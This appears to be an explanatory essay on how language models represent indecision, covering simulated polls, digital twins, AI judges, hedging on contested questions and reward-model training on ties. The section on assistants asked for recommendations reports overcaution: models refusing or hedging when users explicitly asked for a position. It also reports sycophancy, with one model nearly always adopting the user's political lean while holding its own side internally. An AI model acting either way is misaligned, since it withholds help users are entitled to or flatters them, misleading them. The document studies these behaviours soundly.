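The simulated respondents were least accurate for young voters, independents who leaned towards neither party, and people who hadn't voted in 2024. Many undecided voters probably belong to these groups. A persona without a party or a past vote gives the model little to base an estimate on, and the real person may not have decided yet.

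The margin between the parties can't show whether the simulation had the right number of undecided voters. A party leads by 2 points whether the poll has it ahead 45 percent to 43 with 12 percent undecided, or 51 to 49 with nobody undecided. Judging the simulation by the margin is reasonable when the purpose is to predict the winner, because there are no "don't know" votes to count on election day. But five weeks before the election, a campaign also wants to know how many people it could still persuade, and it would plan very differently after the first poll than after the second.

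### Scores that leave out the undecided

Many opinion surveys record "don't know" answers, but researchers can remove them before comparing people with a model. Chapala and colleagues did this in a study of whether language models give socially acceptable answers too often. They compared three models with 5,441 people from a 2020 American election survey on ten questions, including ones about gun regulation and health insurance. They left out everyone who had said "don't know", refused to answer or hadn't been eligible for the question, then rescaled the shares of the remaining answers to add up to 100 percent.

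This removed between 0.3 and 13.7 percent of the people, depending on the question. The models had no "don't know" option, so Chapala and colleagues needed to compare both groups on the same set of answers. That is a fair choice for studying social acceptability, but it lets a model get a perfect score without ever being undecided.

The table shows how much this can matter by comparing the real zoning simulation with two invented ones. Invented poll A has the right balance between the two sides but no undecided people. Invented poll B has the right number of undecided people but swaps the two sides.

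| | Limit | Keep | Don't know | Average error, all answers | Average error without "don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28 | 43 | 29 | | |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59 | 41 | 0 | 20.7 | 19.6 |
| Invented poll A | 39 | 61 | 0 | 19.3 | 0 |
| Invented poll B | 43 | 28 | 29 | 10.0 | 21.1 |

Leaving out the "don't know" answers makes poll A look perfect, even though it made up opinions for 29 percent of the public. Including them in a single average doesn't fully solve the problem, because poll A then scores about as badly as GPT-4o-mini, which also had the wrong side in the lead. Poll B scores best of the three, although anyone using it to advise a city council would recommend the less popular policy. It would be clearer to report the error in the share of undecided people separately from the error in the balance among everyone else. For GPT-4o-mini, those errors are 29 and about 20 points.

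A simulation can also exclude undecided people before it starts. Chapala and colleagues built their simulated population from people's answers about themselves, including their ideology and party, and left out the "don't know" answers there too. Every simulated respondent therefore had a position on the scale from liberal to conservative, although more than a fifth of people in the 1978 General Social Survey chose "don't know" when offered that option. A simulation without such people will probably produce too few undecided answers on other political questions, even if it offers a "don't know" option. Chapala and colleagues plan to add an option to abstain in future work, and they could also include people without an ideology.

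## Digital twins of real people: calibrating a simulated respondent

A simulated poll can be useful if the right number of its respondents are undecided, regardless of which ones. A digital twin represents one real person, so it should be undecided on the same questions as that person. To test how closely a twin can match a person, researchers have given language models hundreds of the person's survey answers or the transcript of a two-hour interview.

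### Totals, patterns and wavering

A simulation should match the population's overall figures, such as the share of people who don't know what they think about zoning. It should also match the pattern of each person's answers across questions, because someone with no opinion on zoning may well have none on the estate tax. And since people waver, a twin asked the same question twice should change its answer about as often as the person it models.

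Suppose 100 people answer questions about zoning and the estate tax. Fifty always take a side, and the other 50 have a 60 percent chance of saying "don't know" each time they answer either question. Simulation A gives every respondent a 30 percent chance of "don't know" on every question. Simulation B copies each person's answers from the first survey and repeats them in every later one.

| Out of 100 | People | Simulation A | Simulation B |
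|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't know" on zoning | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| "Don't know" on the estate tax | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| "Don't know" on both | 18 | 9 | 18 |
| "Don't know" on zoning, and again two weeks later | 18 | 9 | 30 |

Simulation A gets only the totals right. Simulation B gets both the totals and the pattern right, but it turns a temporary "don't know" into a permanent one. Shuffling the names of B's respondents would assign nearly every twin to the wrong person without changing any number in the table. Researchers therefore also have to compare each twin with the person it represents.

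### 164 tests of the Columbia twins

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of this kind. It used a panel of over 2,000 Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences, which took almost two and a half hours on average. To make each twin, the researchers put one person's answers, about 128,000 characters of text, into a prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They then invited the panel members back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article, and gave the twins the same questions.

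The table shows two average scores, accuracy and correlation. Accuracy is 1 minus the distance between the person's answer and the twin's as a share of the scale's range. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 0.83. Correlation is calculated for each outcome and measures whether people who give higher answers have twins that also give higher answers.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation |
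|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None (GPT-4.1 without a persona) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The 500 answers added almost nothing to accuracy, but they improved the correlation. Peng and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with two people of similar background who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins based on demographics might both answer 3, and twins based on all the answers might answer 3 and 5. Each twin is off by one point in both cases, but the second pair's answers are in the right order. Even so, a correlation of 0.20 means the twins' answers account for only about 4 percent of the variation between people.

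Some of that failure is due to the task. A conventional statistical model trained on up to 650 other people's answers to the same new question stayed below 0.29, so 500 old answers may not contain much information about a new one.

The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. This doesn't show indecision, since a thousand twins could all answer 5 out of 7 without being unsure. The twins couldn't express indecision by leaving a question blank, because the researchers had the model try again whenever it did.

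Peng and colleagues describe five distortions, including insufficient individuation, stereotyping, representation bias and ideological bias. Insufficient individuation means that the twins stayed too close to the model's default answers. On average, their answers differed by 0.175 of the scale from those of GPT-4.1 without a persona, and by 0.252 from those of the people they modeled. The twins were also stereotyped, as their answers were even closer (0.132) to those of twins based on demographics alone. The representation bias was that twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. The ideological biases included trusting other people more than the real respondents did and being more willing to accept hiring by algorithm.

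The last distortion, hyper-rationality, probably matters most for indecision. On questions with a correct answer, the twins tended to give it even when the people they simulated didn't know it. Someone who has no idea how online fees work has a good reason to answer "don't know", but that reason doesn't apply to a twin whose training data explains them. Representation bias could make this worse, because people with less education are more likely to choose "don't know" when a survey offers it, and their twins were less accurate.

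### Dividing by the person's own consistency

A twin that gives one answer can't match a person who answers the same question in two different ways. To allow for this, researchers often divide a twin's accuracy by how consistently people repeat their own answers. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, collected the data for this comparison from 1,052 American adults. Each person talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours and filled in several surveys, then repeated the surveys about two weeks later. The first version of the study reported that the twins' accuracy was 85 percent of the participants' own consistency. Park and colleagues have since rebuilt the twins with Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model from Anthropic.

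On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, people repeated their own answers 79.5 percent of the time. No twin was given the person's answer it had to predict.

| Method | Matches the person's answer | Divided by 79.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Twin from demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Twin from the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Twin from interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% |

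A score of 92 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because predicting the same answer for everybody already scores 75 percent. The twin with the most information closed about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency, and the demographic twin closed 5 percent.

These twins did better on some of Columbia's tests. When given both the interview and surveys, they agreed with their own person on 73 percent of answers and with a model that had no persona on 64 percent, reversing the first distortion. Their answers varied 87 percent as much as people's. But in games played for money, they were no closer to human behaviour than demographic twins. The improvement could come from the newer model, the interviews or the questions. Columbia deliberately used new questions, while the General Social Survey is decades old. Three of the study's authors founded a company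 that develops such simulations, though they collected the data before founding it.

The ratio has an odd effect on people who waver. If Clara has an 80 percent chance of supporting a policy each time someone asks and a 20 percent chance of saying "don't know", two of her answers will match 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If Omar is equally likely to support or oppose it, two of his answers will match half the time.

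| | Clara | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the person's own answers match | 68% | 50% |
| Twin that always answers "support" | 80%, ratio 118% | 50%, ratio 100% |
| Twin that wavers exactly as the person does | 68%, ratio 100% | 50%, ratio 100% |

A perfect replica of Clara scores lower than a twin with none of her indecision, while Omar's two twins tie. Clara's twins rank in the same order even before their scores are divided by her consistency, because any score that counts exact matches rewards giving the likeliest answer. The division then treats a person's wavering as noise that a twin shouldn't have to predict.

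That is reasonable for a company that wants each customer's most likely answer, but it is a poor test of whether a twin resembles an undecided person. Park and colleagues list respondents' uncertainty, along with measurement error and real changes of mind, among the reasons answers change.

For a more direct comparison, they also ran the twins of 200 people twice. The twins based on interviews and surveys repeated their answers to the General Social Survey 95 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for the people they represented. On personality questions the figures were 91 and 58 percent, and in the games 87 and 53 percent. The people may have changed their minds in two weeks, but probably not often, because their answers were steadier than one would expect from earlier long-term studies of most of the same questions. By this measure the twins are much more like Simulation B than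 like people.

### Respondents who resemble nobody

Most simulated polls use a few demographic facts about each respondent, and two tests from 2026 show that it means little when their totals look right.

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, treat a respondent's answers to 100 questions as a single point and measure how far each real person is from the nearest simulated respondent. They find the distance within which 95 percent of people have a simulated respondent, then divide it by the corresponding distance between real people. A result of 1 means the simulation resembles the population as closely as another sample of real people would. A higher number means some people have no close counterpart in the simulation.

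They tested six language models on two American surveys and compared them with three statistical baselines. The first draws each answer separately from the human totals, as Simulation A does. The second, a latent class model, does the same after sorting people into two groups, each with its own totals. The third, a Gaussian copula, reproduces the totals and how strongly the answers to each pair of questions correlate.

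| | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| The same models, adjusted to the human totals | 1.13 to 1.15 | 1.18 to 1.23 |
| Each answer drawn separately | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Latent class model with two groups | 1.11 | 1.14 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |

All six models did worse than drawing each answer separately, which produces respondents with no coherent views. Some models, such as Llama 3.3, produced mostly typical respondents and left out unusual ones. On the election survey, Qwen3.5-9B and others produced combinations of answers unlike those of any real respondent. The comparison favored the baselines, because the researchers fitted them to the same people they used for the test, while the models received only a few traits and up to three of the simulated respondent's earlier answers. Using larger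 models, more reasoning or a full history of earlier answers made some results close to or better than those from separate draws, but no setting beat the copula baseline.

A simulation could get a perfect result here without preserving indecision. The distance leaves out any question that either respondent didn't validly answer. If a survey codes "don't know" as a missing answer, a simulated respondent with an opinion on everything isn't penalized for answering questions where the real person said "don't know".

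In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, Doudkin (2026) looked for answers that no simulated respondent gives. He used "check all that apply" questions and panels of up to 500 personas, each with four demographic traits. His three best-matched surveys had 128 combinations of a model and an answer option, and in 66 of them no persona picked the option. Some of these options were common among real people. About 22 percent of Americans reported a visit to an emergency room, but in two of five models no persona did. Immigration was a leading concern for 23 percent of Germans, but for no persona in two of three simulated German panels.

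If answers this common can vanish, a rarer one such as "don't know" on presidential approval, which only about 3 percent of people give, could easily vanish too. This diagnostic also requires no human data, because it only counts the options that no simulated respondent chose.

Doudkin also asked the models directly, without personas, what share of the population would choose each option. The average error was 6.3 points, compared with 12.4 for the panels, and the direct question was more accurate in all nine comparisons. Because a model can produce accurate totals without simulating anybody, accurate totals are no evidence that the simulated people are realistic.

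### Repairing the totals

When researchers know how many real people gave each answer, they can adjust the simulated answers to match. This helped in Kumagae and Kaneko's test, where the adjusted models beat the first baseline but not the copula. However, the adjustment can correct only how often simulated respondents are undecided, not which ones are.

Researchers can also include national survey results in the prompt. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave three models a Taiwanese voter's answers to 28 questions, along with the national results for 14 others, and asked them to predict that voter's answers to the 14. The best of the three got 52 percent right. Always choosing the most common answer got 47 percent, and a statistical model trained on other voters' data got 58 percent.

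Even with access to the national results, the models' predictions didn't always vary as much as real answers. One question asked whether it would be good to have a strong leader who ignores parliament and elections. The models' answers varied less than half as much as people's, and the trained statistical model's only a fifth as much. Choosing the most likely answer for each person, which can remove "don't know" from a simulated poll, therefore makes the results of conventional statistical models less varied too.

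A simulation can match group averages more closely without getting better at predicting individuals. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, tested two small, older models on a survey of 30 European countries. Adding the country's name to a short description raised the typical correlation between simulated and real national averages from -0.03 to 0.52. Further personal details did not consistently help, and the models' ability to distinguish between people within a country stayed close to zero.

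### How many people is a simulation worth?

A simulated poll can have a million respondents at little cost, and the usual margin of error would then be tiny even if the result were wrong. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Survey Simulations*, deal with this by limiting how many simulated answers count. For k simulated answers with an average of p, a 95 percent confidence interval is roughly

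p ± 1.96 × c × √(p(1 - p)/k)

where c is a number slightly above 1 that widens the interval. In their example, 40 percent of people would give some answer, but the model gives it 60 percent of the time. Leaving out c, an interval based on 10 simulated answers that average 60 percent runs from about 30 to 90 percent and includes the truth. With 100 answers it runs from about 50 to 70 percent and excludes it. More simulated answers make the poll more confident about the wrong number.

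To choose k, the researcher takes similar questions that real people have already answered and counts how often the simulated interval misses the human average for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The researcher then picks the largest k for which the share of misses, at that k and every smaller one, is at most half the permitted error, or 2.5 percent for a 95 percent interval. The permitted error is halved because the human averages are themselves estimates from samples.

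Huang and colleagues prove that the resulting interval for a new question contains the truth with probability at least about 1 - α - √(2/m), where α is the permitted error and m is the number of earlier questions. With α at 5 percent and 200 earlier questions, the guaranteed probability is only about 85 percent, so the method needs many comparable questions. The chosen k can also be read as the number of real people the simulation is equivalent to.

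The method could be applied to the share of "don't know" answers. If a model never gives that answer, its simulated share is zero, so the formula gives an interval of zero width whatever k is. That interval misses the human share on every earlier question where anyone was undecided. If that is nearly all of them, the rule sets k to 0 and returns an interval from 0 to 100 percent, which means the simulation is worth no respondents on this point. This usefully warns readers of the poll, but it doesn't make any simulated respondent less decided, or even make their answers more varied.

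### Could a twin learn to waver?

Cao and colleagues (2025) used two international surveys to fine-tune models on how a group's answers divide. According to Wang, this brought the simulated distributions closer to the real ones, though results were weaker on questions the models hadn't seen. A model trained this way might learn that 29 percent of a group has no opinion on zoning, but it wouldn't learn whether the same people are undecided every time, so the training doesn't reproduce an individual's indecision.

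Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, on the interviews and answers of some participants and tested it on others. It matched 75.2 percent of their answers to the General Social Survey, and its answers varied 90 percent as much as people's. The same training with demographics alone reached 62.2 percent, so most of the gain came from the detailed information about each person. But training on one answer per person to each question gives the model no examples of people wavering. Including both of a person's answers, two weeks apart, would provide some.

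Asking a model for probabilities instead of a single answer is the most promising fix, because a probability can represent an individual's hesitation. Verasight's later pipeline used probabilities to keep "don't know" in its polls. In Doudkin's study, they gave every option some support, though this is almost guaranteed because any probability above zero counts. They also reduced the average error by 4.5 to 7.3 points in all eight comparisons where people could tick as many options as they liked. Where people could tick at most two, two of the three models gave probabilities that added up to more than six options per person, and the error rose until Doudkin scaled the probabilities down.

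For 200 people, Park and colleagues asked the twins for the probability of every answer. These probabilities were well calibrated: answers given a 30 percent chance, for example, occurred about 30 percent of the time. The demographic twins' probabilities were also well calibrated, but they barely differed from the overall split in the sample. A Brier skill score measures how much a forecast improves on always predicting that split, where 0 means no improvement and 1 means a perfect forecast. The demographic twins scored 0.03, and the twins based on interviews and surveys scored 0.28.

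A well-calibrated probability can still misrepresent a person. Suppose 100 digital twins each give their person a 50 percent chance of supporting zoning reform. The forecast is equally well calibrated whether all 100 people are wavering or half firmly support the reform and half firmly oppose it. If researchers draw each twin's answer at random from its probabilities, the twins will waver as the people do in the first case. In the second, about half the twins will change their answer from one survey to the next, although none of the people would. The model's uncertainty about people's views would then look like indecision on their part.

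Repeated answers from the same people could separate these cases, and Park and colleagues already have such answers. For a single question, researchers could compare people whose twins gave nearly even probabilities with people whose twins were almost certain. If the first group changed their answers more often over the two weeks, the probabilities would contain some information about who is undecided. Comparing people within one question matters because nearly everyone wavers more on some questions than on others.

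## Contested questions: language models as writers, judges and debaters

The simulated respondents in the zoning poll always took a side. But when users ask an AI assistant a contested question directly, it often writes a balanced essay without reaching a verdict. Developers now also use language models to judge other models' answers, so it matters whether the models stay balanced when they act as judges.

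### About 900 questions without a consensus

Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, gave the same questions to language models in three roles. The questions, about 900 from ten datasets, each had two opposing answers. They cover moral dilemmas, etiquette, politics, unsolved scientific problems ("Are there parallel universes?") and matters of taste, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. Where a dataset included people's answers, the researchers generally kept a question only if its most common answer had at most 70 percent of the votes. For most of the other datasets, they relied on the subject matter being contested.

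This method finds disagreement between people. It can't show how many of them were undecided, because they weren't given a "both" or "neutral" option. The test can show whether a model's neutrality depends on its role, but not how neutral it should be.

As a writer, the model gave its reasons and ended with a verdict such as "Yes", "No" or "Both". As a judge, it read two essays of up to 100 words each, which another copy of the same model had written for opposing sides. In one version, the judge compared the essays and named a winner or a tie. In another, it scored each essay separately, and equal scores counted as neutral. In the debates, two copies argued for three rounds and a third picked a winner or called a tie, so the debate results also reflect the judge's decisions.

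The table shows how often each model was neutral, as a percentage averaged over the ten datasets.

| Model | Writer | Judge comparing essays | Judge scoring essays | Judge of a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 61 | 6 | 61 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 72 | 11 | 33 | 36 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61 | 0.3 | 38 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69 | 0.4 | 29 | 62 |
| Mistral 7B | 88 | 13 | 33 | 38 |

All five models were much less neutral when they compared two essays than when they wrote their own answers. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and their makers have since replaced them.

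### Is picking a winner the same as taking a side?

The prompt helped the models stay neutral as writers by offering them a neutral verdict. Radharapu and colleagues also gave GPT-4o nine of the ten datasets without that offer and classified its free-form answers. Its average neutrality fell from 71 to 38 percent. On questions with conflicting evidence online, such as whether Adam and Eve were real historical figures, it fell from 85 to 31 percent. Offering a neutral verdict therefore affects a model much as a "don't know" option affects survey respondents. GPT-4o was still more neutral when writing freely than when comparing essays, but the gap was much smaller than in the table.

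The judges also had a different task. Their prompt told them to weigh helpfulness, accuracy, depth and similar qualities, and someone can think a question is open while finding one essay better than the other. Transcripts support this reading, since the judges attended more to reasoning and presentation than to the essay's side.

Equal scores are weak evidence of neutrality, because a judge that gave every essay a 7, 8 or 9 at random would score two essays equally a third of the time, about as often as GPT-4o and Mistral did.

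Radharapu and colleagues tested every combination of debating model and judging model. As a judge, Claude called a tie in 8 to 11 percent of debates and Llama 3.1 8B in 62 to 65 percent, whichever model argued. The researchers conclude that a judge's stance is probably inherent. But a judge can call ties at a steady rate and still pick different winners depending on which model argues, so to show a fixed stance they would have to check that the same side keeps winning.

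### AI judges as a source of training data

AI judges now make many of the comparisons that paid annotators used to make, and developers train reward models on them. When a judge picks a winner, the training data records only that choice, not the reason for it. If Llama 3.1 70B compared 1,000 pairs of essays from this benchmark, about 3 would come out as ties. The other 997 would look like definite preferences, and the reward model's training data wouldn't show which ones were close calls.

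People who have to choose also hide their hesitation, but hesitant annotators at least tend to choose differently from one another. A single language model judging every comparison may keep making the same choice. On the questions that people had also answered, the judges that were most consistent over three rounds were the worst at matching how the human answers were divided.

A panel of models may keep more of the disagreement than a single model does. In one example from *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven people agreed on which of two answers was more cautious and which was more direct, but split 2 to 5 on which was better, while twenty-one language models split 8 to 13. None of the people or models called a tie, so the panel preserved the disagreement but recorded no indecision.

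Some procedures leave almost no room for a tie. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared the probabilities that a judge gave to "A" and "B" as its next word and took the higher one as its vote. A 51 to 49 split therefore counted the same as a 99 to 1 split. The study counted exact ties, which occurred in 0.15 percent of judgments, as votes for the answer that the dataset listed as rejected.

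*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) describes two ways for raters to show that they find more than one answer reasonable. They can mark every reasonable answer, or choose "Maybe" when both "Yes" and "No" are reasonable. Either would help only if developers looked for the problem, which common tests of AI judges can hide. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reports that combining people's ratings into a single label often made AI judges seem as good as people on contested items. When the researchers compared individual human raters with the judges on equal terms, people did better overall on all three benchmarks.

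### "Equal" and "Depends" in moral dilemmas

Models can also be very indecisive when the options allow it. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) measured 24 language models' own priorities among 16 values, including truthfulness and privacy. For stated preferences, it asked the models which of two values should come first when the two conflict. For revealed preferences, it gave them 3,000 moral dilemmas with two possible actions and counted each choice as a win for the values behind the chosen action.

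In one version the models had to pick a side, and in another they could also answer "Equal" or "Depends". With these options, the models gave neutral answers to between 48.2 and 100 percent of the questions about stated preferences. In the dilemmas, the Llama models mostly kept choosing an action, while versions of Mistral-3-8B almost never did.

This contrasts sharply with the kidney experiments, where most models almost never flipped the coin. The wording may explain some of the difference. "It depends" is a sensible reply to a question about truthfulness and privacy that gives no facts, and it sounds more thoughtful than flipping a coin. The "Depends" option also included "cannot decide", so it combined conditional preferences with incomparability.

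Mahajan and colleagues then ranked the values by each method and measured the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side in both parts, the correlation was about 0.2. When it could be neutral in stating its preferences but still had to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation rose to about 0.7. The correlation also rose markedly for other models. The rankings left out neutral answers, so the correlations probably rose because many of the forced answers had reflected little or no preference.

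Allowing neutral answers in both parts brought the correlation close to zero or below it for many models. This doesn't show that the models act against their stated values. The researchers excluded models that were neutral more than 99 percent of the time, but one just under that limit would have made only about 30 choices in 3,000 dilemmas, far too few to rank 16 values, which form 120 pairs. Mahajan and colleagues conclude that researchers should model neutral answers instead of discarding them. That seems right, since neutral answers are nearly all the data for such a model.

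### When the user wants a recommendation

Users also complain that assistants hedge too much. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) that its previous model could seem "overly cautious or preachy" and promised more direct answers with fewer caveats. It illustrated the change with sample conversations but gave no measurement of hedging.

In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) measured how often assistants avoid a verdict. They put 220 contested questions to six models, posing as users who leaned one way and wanted help thinking the question through. On public policy, Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B reached no verdict in about 88 percent of replies. The other four models each did this in no more than a quarter of replies. All six pushed their own view much harder on moral questions than on policy, so an assistant that seems evasive about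 student debt may still argue for a view on whether to report a colleague.

These users asked for help thinking, and some real users would be happy without a verdict. *MillStone* (2025) is a clearer test of excessive hedging because its prompts explicitly asked for a position. Claude Opus 4 refused in more than 30 percent of its responses on 19 controversial issues, and in 74.4 percent on reparations for slavery. The other models refused 0.2 percent of the time on average.

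Other evidence counts against a general tendency to hedge. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had people discuss a donation with a chatbot or another person, and the chatbots stated their opinion more often than the human advisers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people and models tried to persuade quiz-takers, and the people used hedging words about 40 percent more often than the models. Over-hedging seems limited to certain models on certain subjects, mostly political ones.

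### A hedging assistant that is decisive about people

The same model can hedge as an assistant and be decisive when it models people. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku were neutral on most contested questions as writers, yet they nearly always chose a patient in the kidney experiments. Training an assistant to avoid political verdicts affects the answers it gives as itself, but doesn't necessarily change its estimate of what a nurse in Ohio thinks, or teach it that the nurse may have no opinion. When a survey prompt then requires one answer from a list, the model gives one.

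A judge that always picks a winner can still train an assistant to hedge, if it regularly prefers the more cautious of two answers. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about images. After the model was trained on an AI judge's preferences, the share of its responses on one benchmark with at least one hedge, such as "appears to be", rose from 11 to 55 percent.

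A judge can also have the opposite effect. *Beacon* (2025) includes a prompt that tells an AI judge to "actively punish responses that use evasive language". Either kind of judge would change how the assistant writes without giving it information about how often people are undecided.

### Does a balanced essay reflect indecision?

Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer avoided verdicts on policy equally often, but when Pradhan and colleagues made them choose, Muse took a strong position on 73 percent of the questions and Sonnet on 4 percent. Balanced replies can therefore come from a model with strong leanings or from one with hardly any.

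A forced choice is an imperfect guide to the views behind an essay, though. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that models have strong, repeatable preferences among options with no clear winner, but that small changes to the question can radically alter them. Muse's strong positions might partly depend on how the researchers asked.

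Pradhan and colleagues also examined the internal activity of the three models where they had access to it. They trained a probe, a simple statistical model that reads information from that activity. Ministral 14B almost always went along with the user's political lean, but the probe identified with 88 percent accuracy which side Ministral itself chose under pressure, compared with a 53 percent baseline. They then altered the internal activity to push against the model's own side. On a scale from -4 to 4, the average reply from Qwen3.8-27B moved from 1.29 in favour of its own side to 1.76 against it.

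So a model can lean toward one side without showing it in its text, and that lean can affect its advice. The evidence is less conclusive for Muse, because the same intervention barely changed its replies. A model that leans one way can still be undecided, as a person can.

Hedging words are also a poor guide. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged only 25 percent of their wrong answers to factual questions, compared with 11 percent of their right ones. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), the model that hedged most, QwQ-32B, was also the most likely to commit to a verdict early in its reasoning. Hedging can also favour one side, as in *Clash of Languages* (2026), where all the models hedged more on average when arguing against a proposal than for it.

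Which questions a model is neutral on should be more informative than how it phrases its answers. If neutrality reflected division among people, it should be common on questions where people are known to be split. In Radharapu and colleagues' data, the five writer models were neutral on an average of 50 percent of questions in the four datasets with people's answers, and on 84 percent in the other six. The four include puzzles about who caused an accident or which event explains another, while the other six cover politics, taste, customs and unsolved problems. Nobody measured how divided people are on those six, so they may be even more divided there. But a more likely explanation is that the models had learned to be neutral about subjects that sound controversial.

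The small-improvement test could help distinguish indecision from a balanced writing style. Suppose a model writes a balanced essay on whether to travel by train or by plane, and the researcher then makes the train slightly faster. An indifferent model should recommend the train, while one that finds the two incomparable should still vary its choice when forced to pick. If the model picks the plane every time, both before and after the change, it probably preferred the plane even when it wrote the balanced essay.

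## Training a reward model: what happens to ties

Some annotation forms let people call two chatbot responses a tie instead of picking one. When training a reward model, developers usually either treat the tied responses as equally good or throw the comparison away. Both choices lose the difference between someone like Marta, who finds two desserts equal, and someone like Joel, who can't rank them.

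### "Equally good" and "can't compare"

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes an early experiment in which people taught programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots by comparing video clips one or two seconds long. For each pair, they could pick either clip, say the two were equally good, or say they couldn't compare them.

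The researchers stored a judgment as two weights, 1 for the chosen clip and 0 for the other. If the person judged the clips equally good, each got a half. The researchers left "can't compare" judgments out of the database, so they trained the reward model on ties like Marta's but not on ties like Joel's.

This was reasonable for the purpose. People spent three to five seconds on a typical comparison, and many clips were probably just hard to read. The aim was also to get a robot to do a backflip, which doesn't require an accurate record of people's hesitation. Christiano and colleagues noted that ties give the reward model significant information "as long as they are not too common". They also assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, which allows for slips, but they used the same rate however hard the comparison was.

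Later datasets recorded more about how strong a preference was. In MultiPref, a set of about 10,000 comparisons of chatbot responses, annotators say whether one response is significantly better than the other, slightly better, or tied with it. In HelpSteer2, annotators score each response from 1 to 5, so a tie is a pair of equal scores. But developers often removed weak preferences before training. For Llama 3, its 2024 family of models, Meta kept pairs in which annotators had called one response "significantly better" or "better" and discarded pairs of similar responses, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) report in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*.

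Some recent projects keep the ties. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which trains a reward model for generated video, uses a formula that gives ties their own probability. *EditReward* (2025), which describes a reward model for edited images, argues that tied images often have opposite strengths. For example, one may follow the instructions better while the other looks better. It turns each such tie into two training examples, with a different image as the winner in each. Those images seem more like Joel's desserts than Marta's, although the annotator recorded only a "tie".

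If an AI judge supplies the labels, the data may contain few ties to keep. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 labeled only 4.25 percent of single-question comparisons as ties, even though that label also covered pairs where both responses were poor.

### What a half-and-half label does

Training changes the scores to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the model's predictions fit the labels. Let d be A's lead over B in score, and let σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(-d)) be the chance of choosing A under the Bradley-Terry formula. The loss is then

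A wins: -log σ(d)

Tie: -½ log σ(d) - ½ log σ(-d)

| A's lead over B | Loss if the label is "A wins" | Loss if the label is a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1.55 |

When A wins, the loss keeps falling as A's score rises further above B's, but for a tie, the loss is lowest when the scores are equal. If the scores differ by d, the gradient moves them back together with strength σ(d) - ½, which is 0.23 when d is 1 and 0.45 when d is 3.

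This calculation doesn't include the annotator's reason for the tie. Two annotators who firmly disagree also have the same effect as two who both call a tie, because one vote for each side adds up to the same total as two half-and-half labels. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) explains that Chatbot Arena's ratings have also counted a tie as half a win and half a loss.

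It also limits what EditReward's method could do in a simpler model. If each image had a single score and the loss were the one above, two opposing examples would pull the scores together twice as strongly as one tie. The examples could teach the model about opposite strengths only if it could represent those strengths separately, for example with one score for following instructions and another for looks.

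### An improvement that settles nothing

Suppose an annotator can't choose between a short answer, A, and a detailed one, B. The developer corrects a typo in A to get A+. The annotator prefers A+ to A, but still can't choose between A+ and B.

| Comparison | Label | What the scores must do |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Tie | A = B |
| A+ and B | Tie | A+ = B |
| A+ and A | A+ wins | A+ > A |

As with Joel's desserts, no set of single scores fits all three labels.

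Training will still produce scores, because it minimizes the total loss even when no scores fit every comparison. If each comparison occurs equally often, the loss is lowest when A+ scores about 0.76 above B and A scores about 0.76 below it. The model then predicts that the annotator will choose A+ over B 68 percent of the time, and B over A 68 percent of the time. A developer who uses it to select the best response will get A+ every time. In the model's ranking, correcting a typo moves the short answer from below the detailed one to above it, even though the annotator is exactly as undecided as before.

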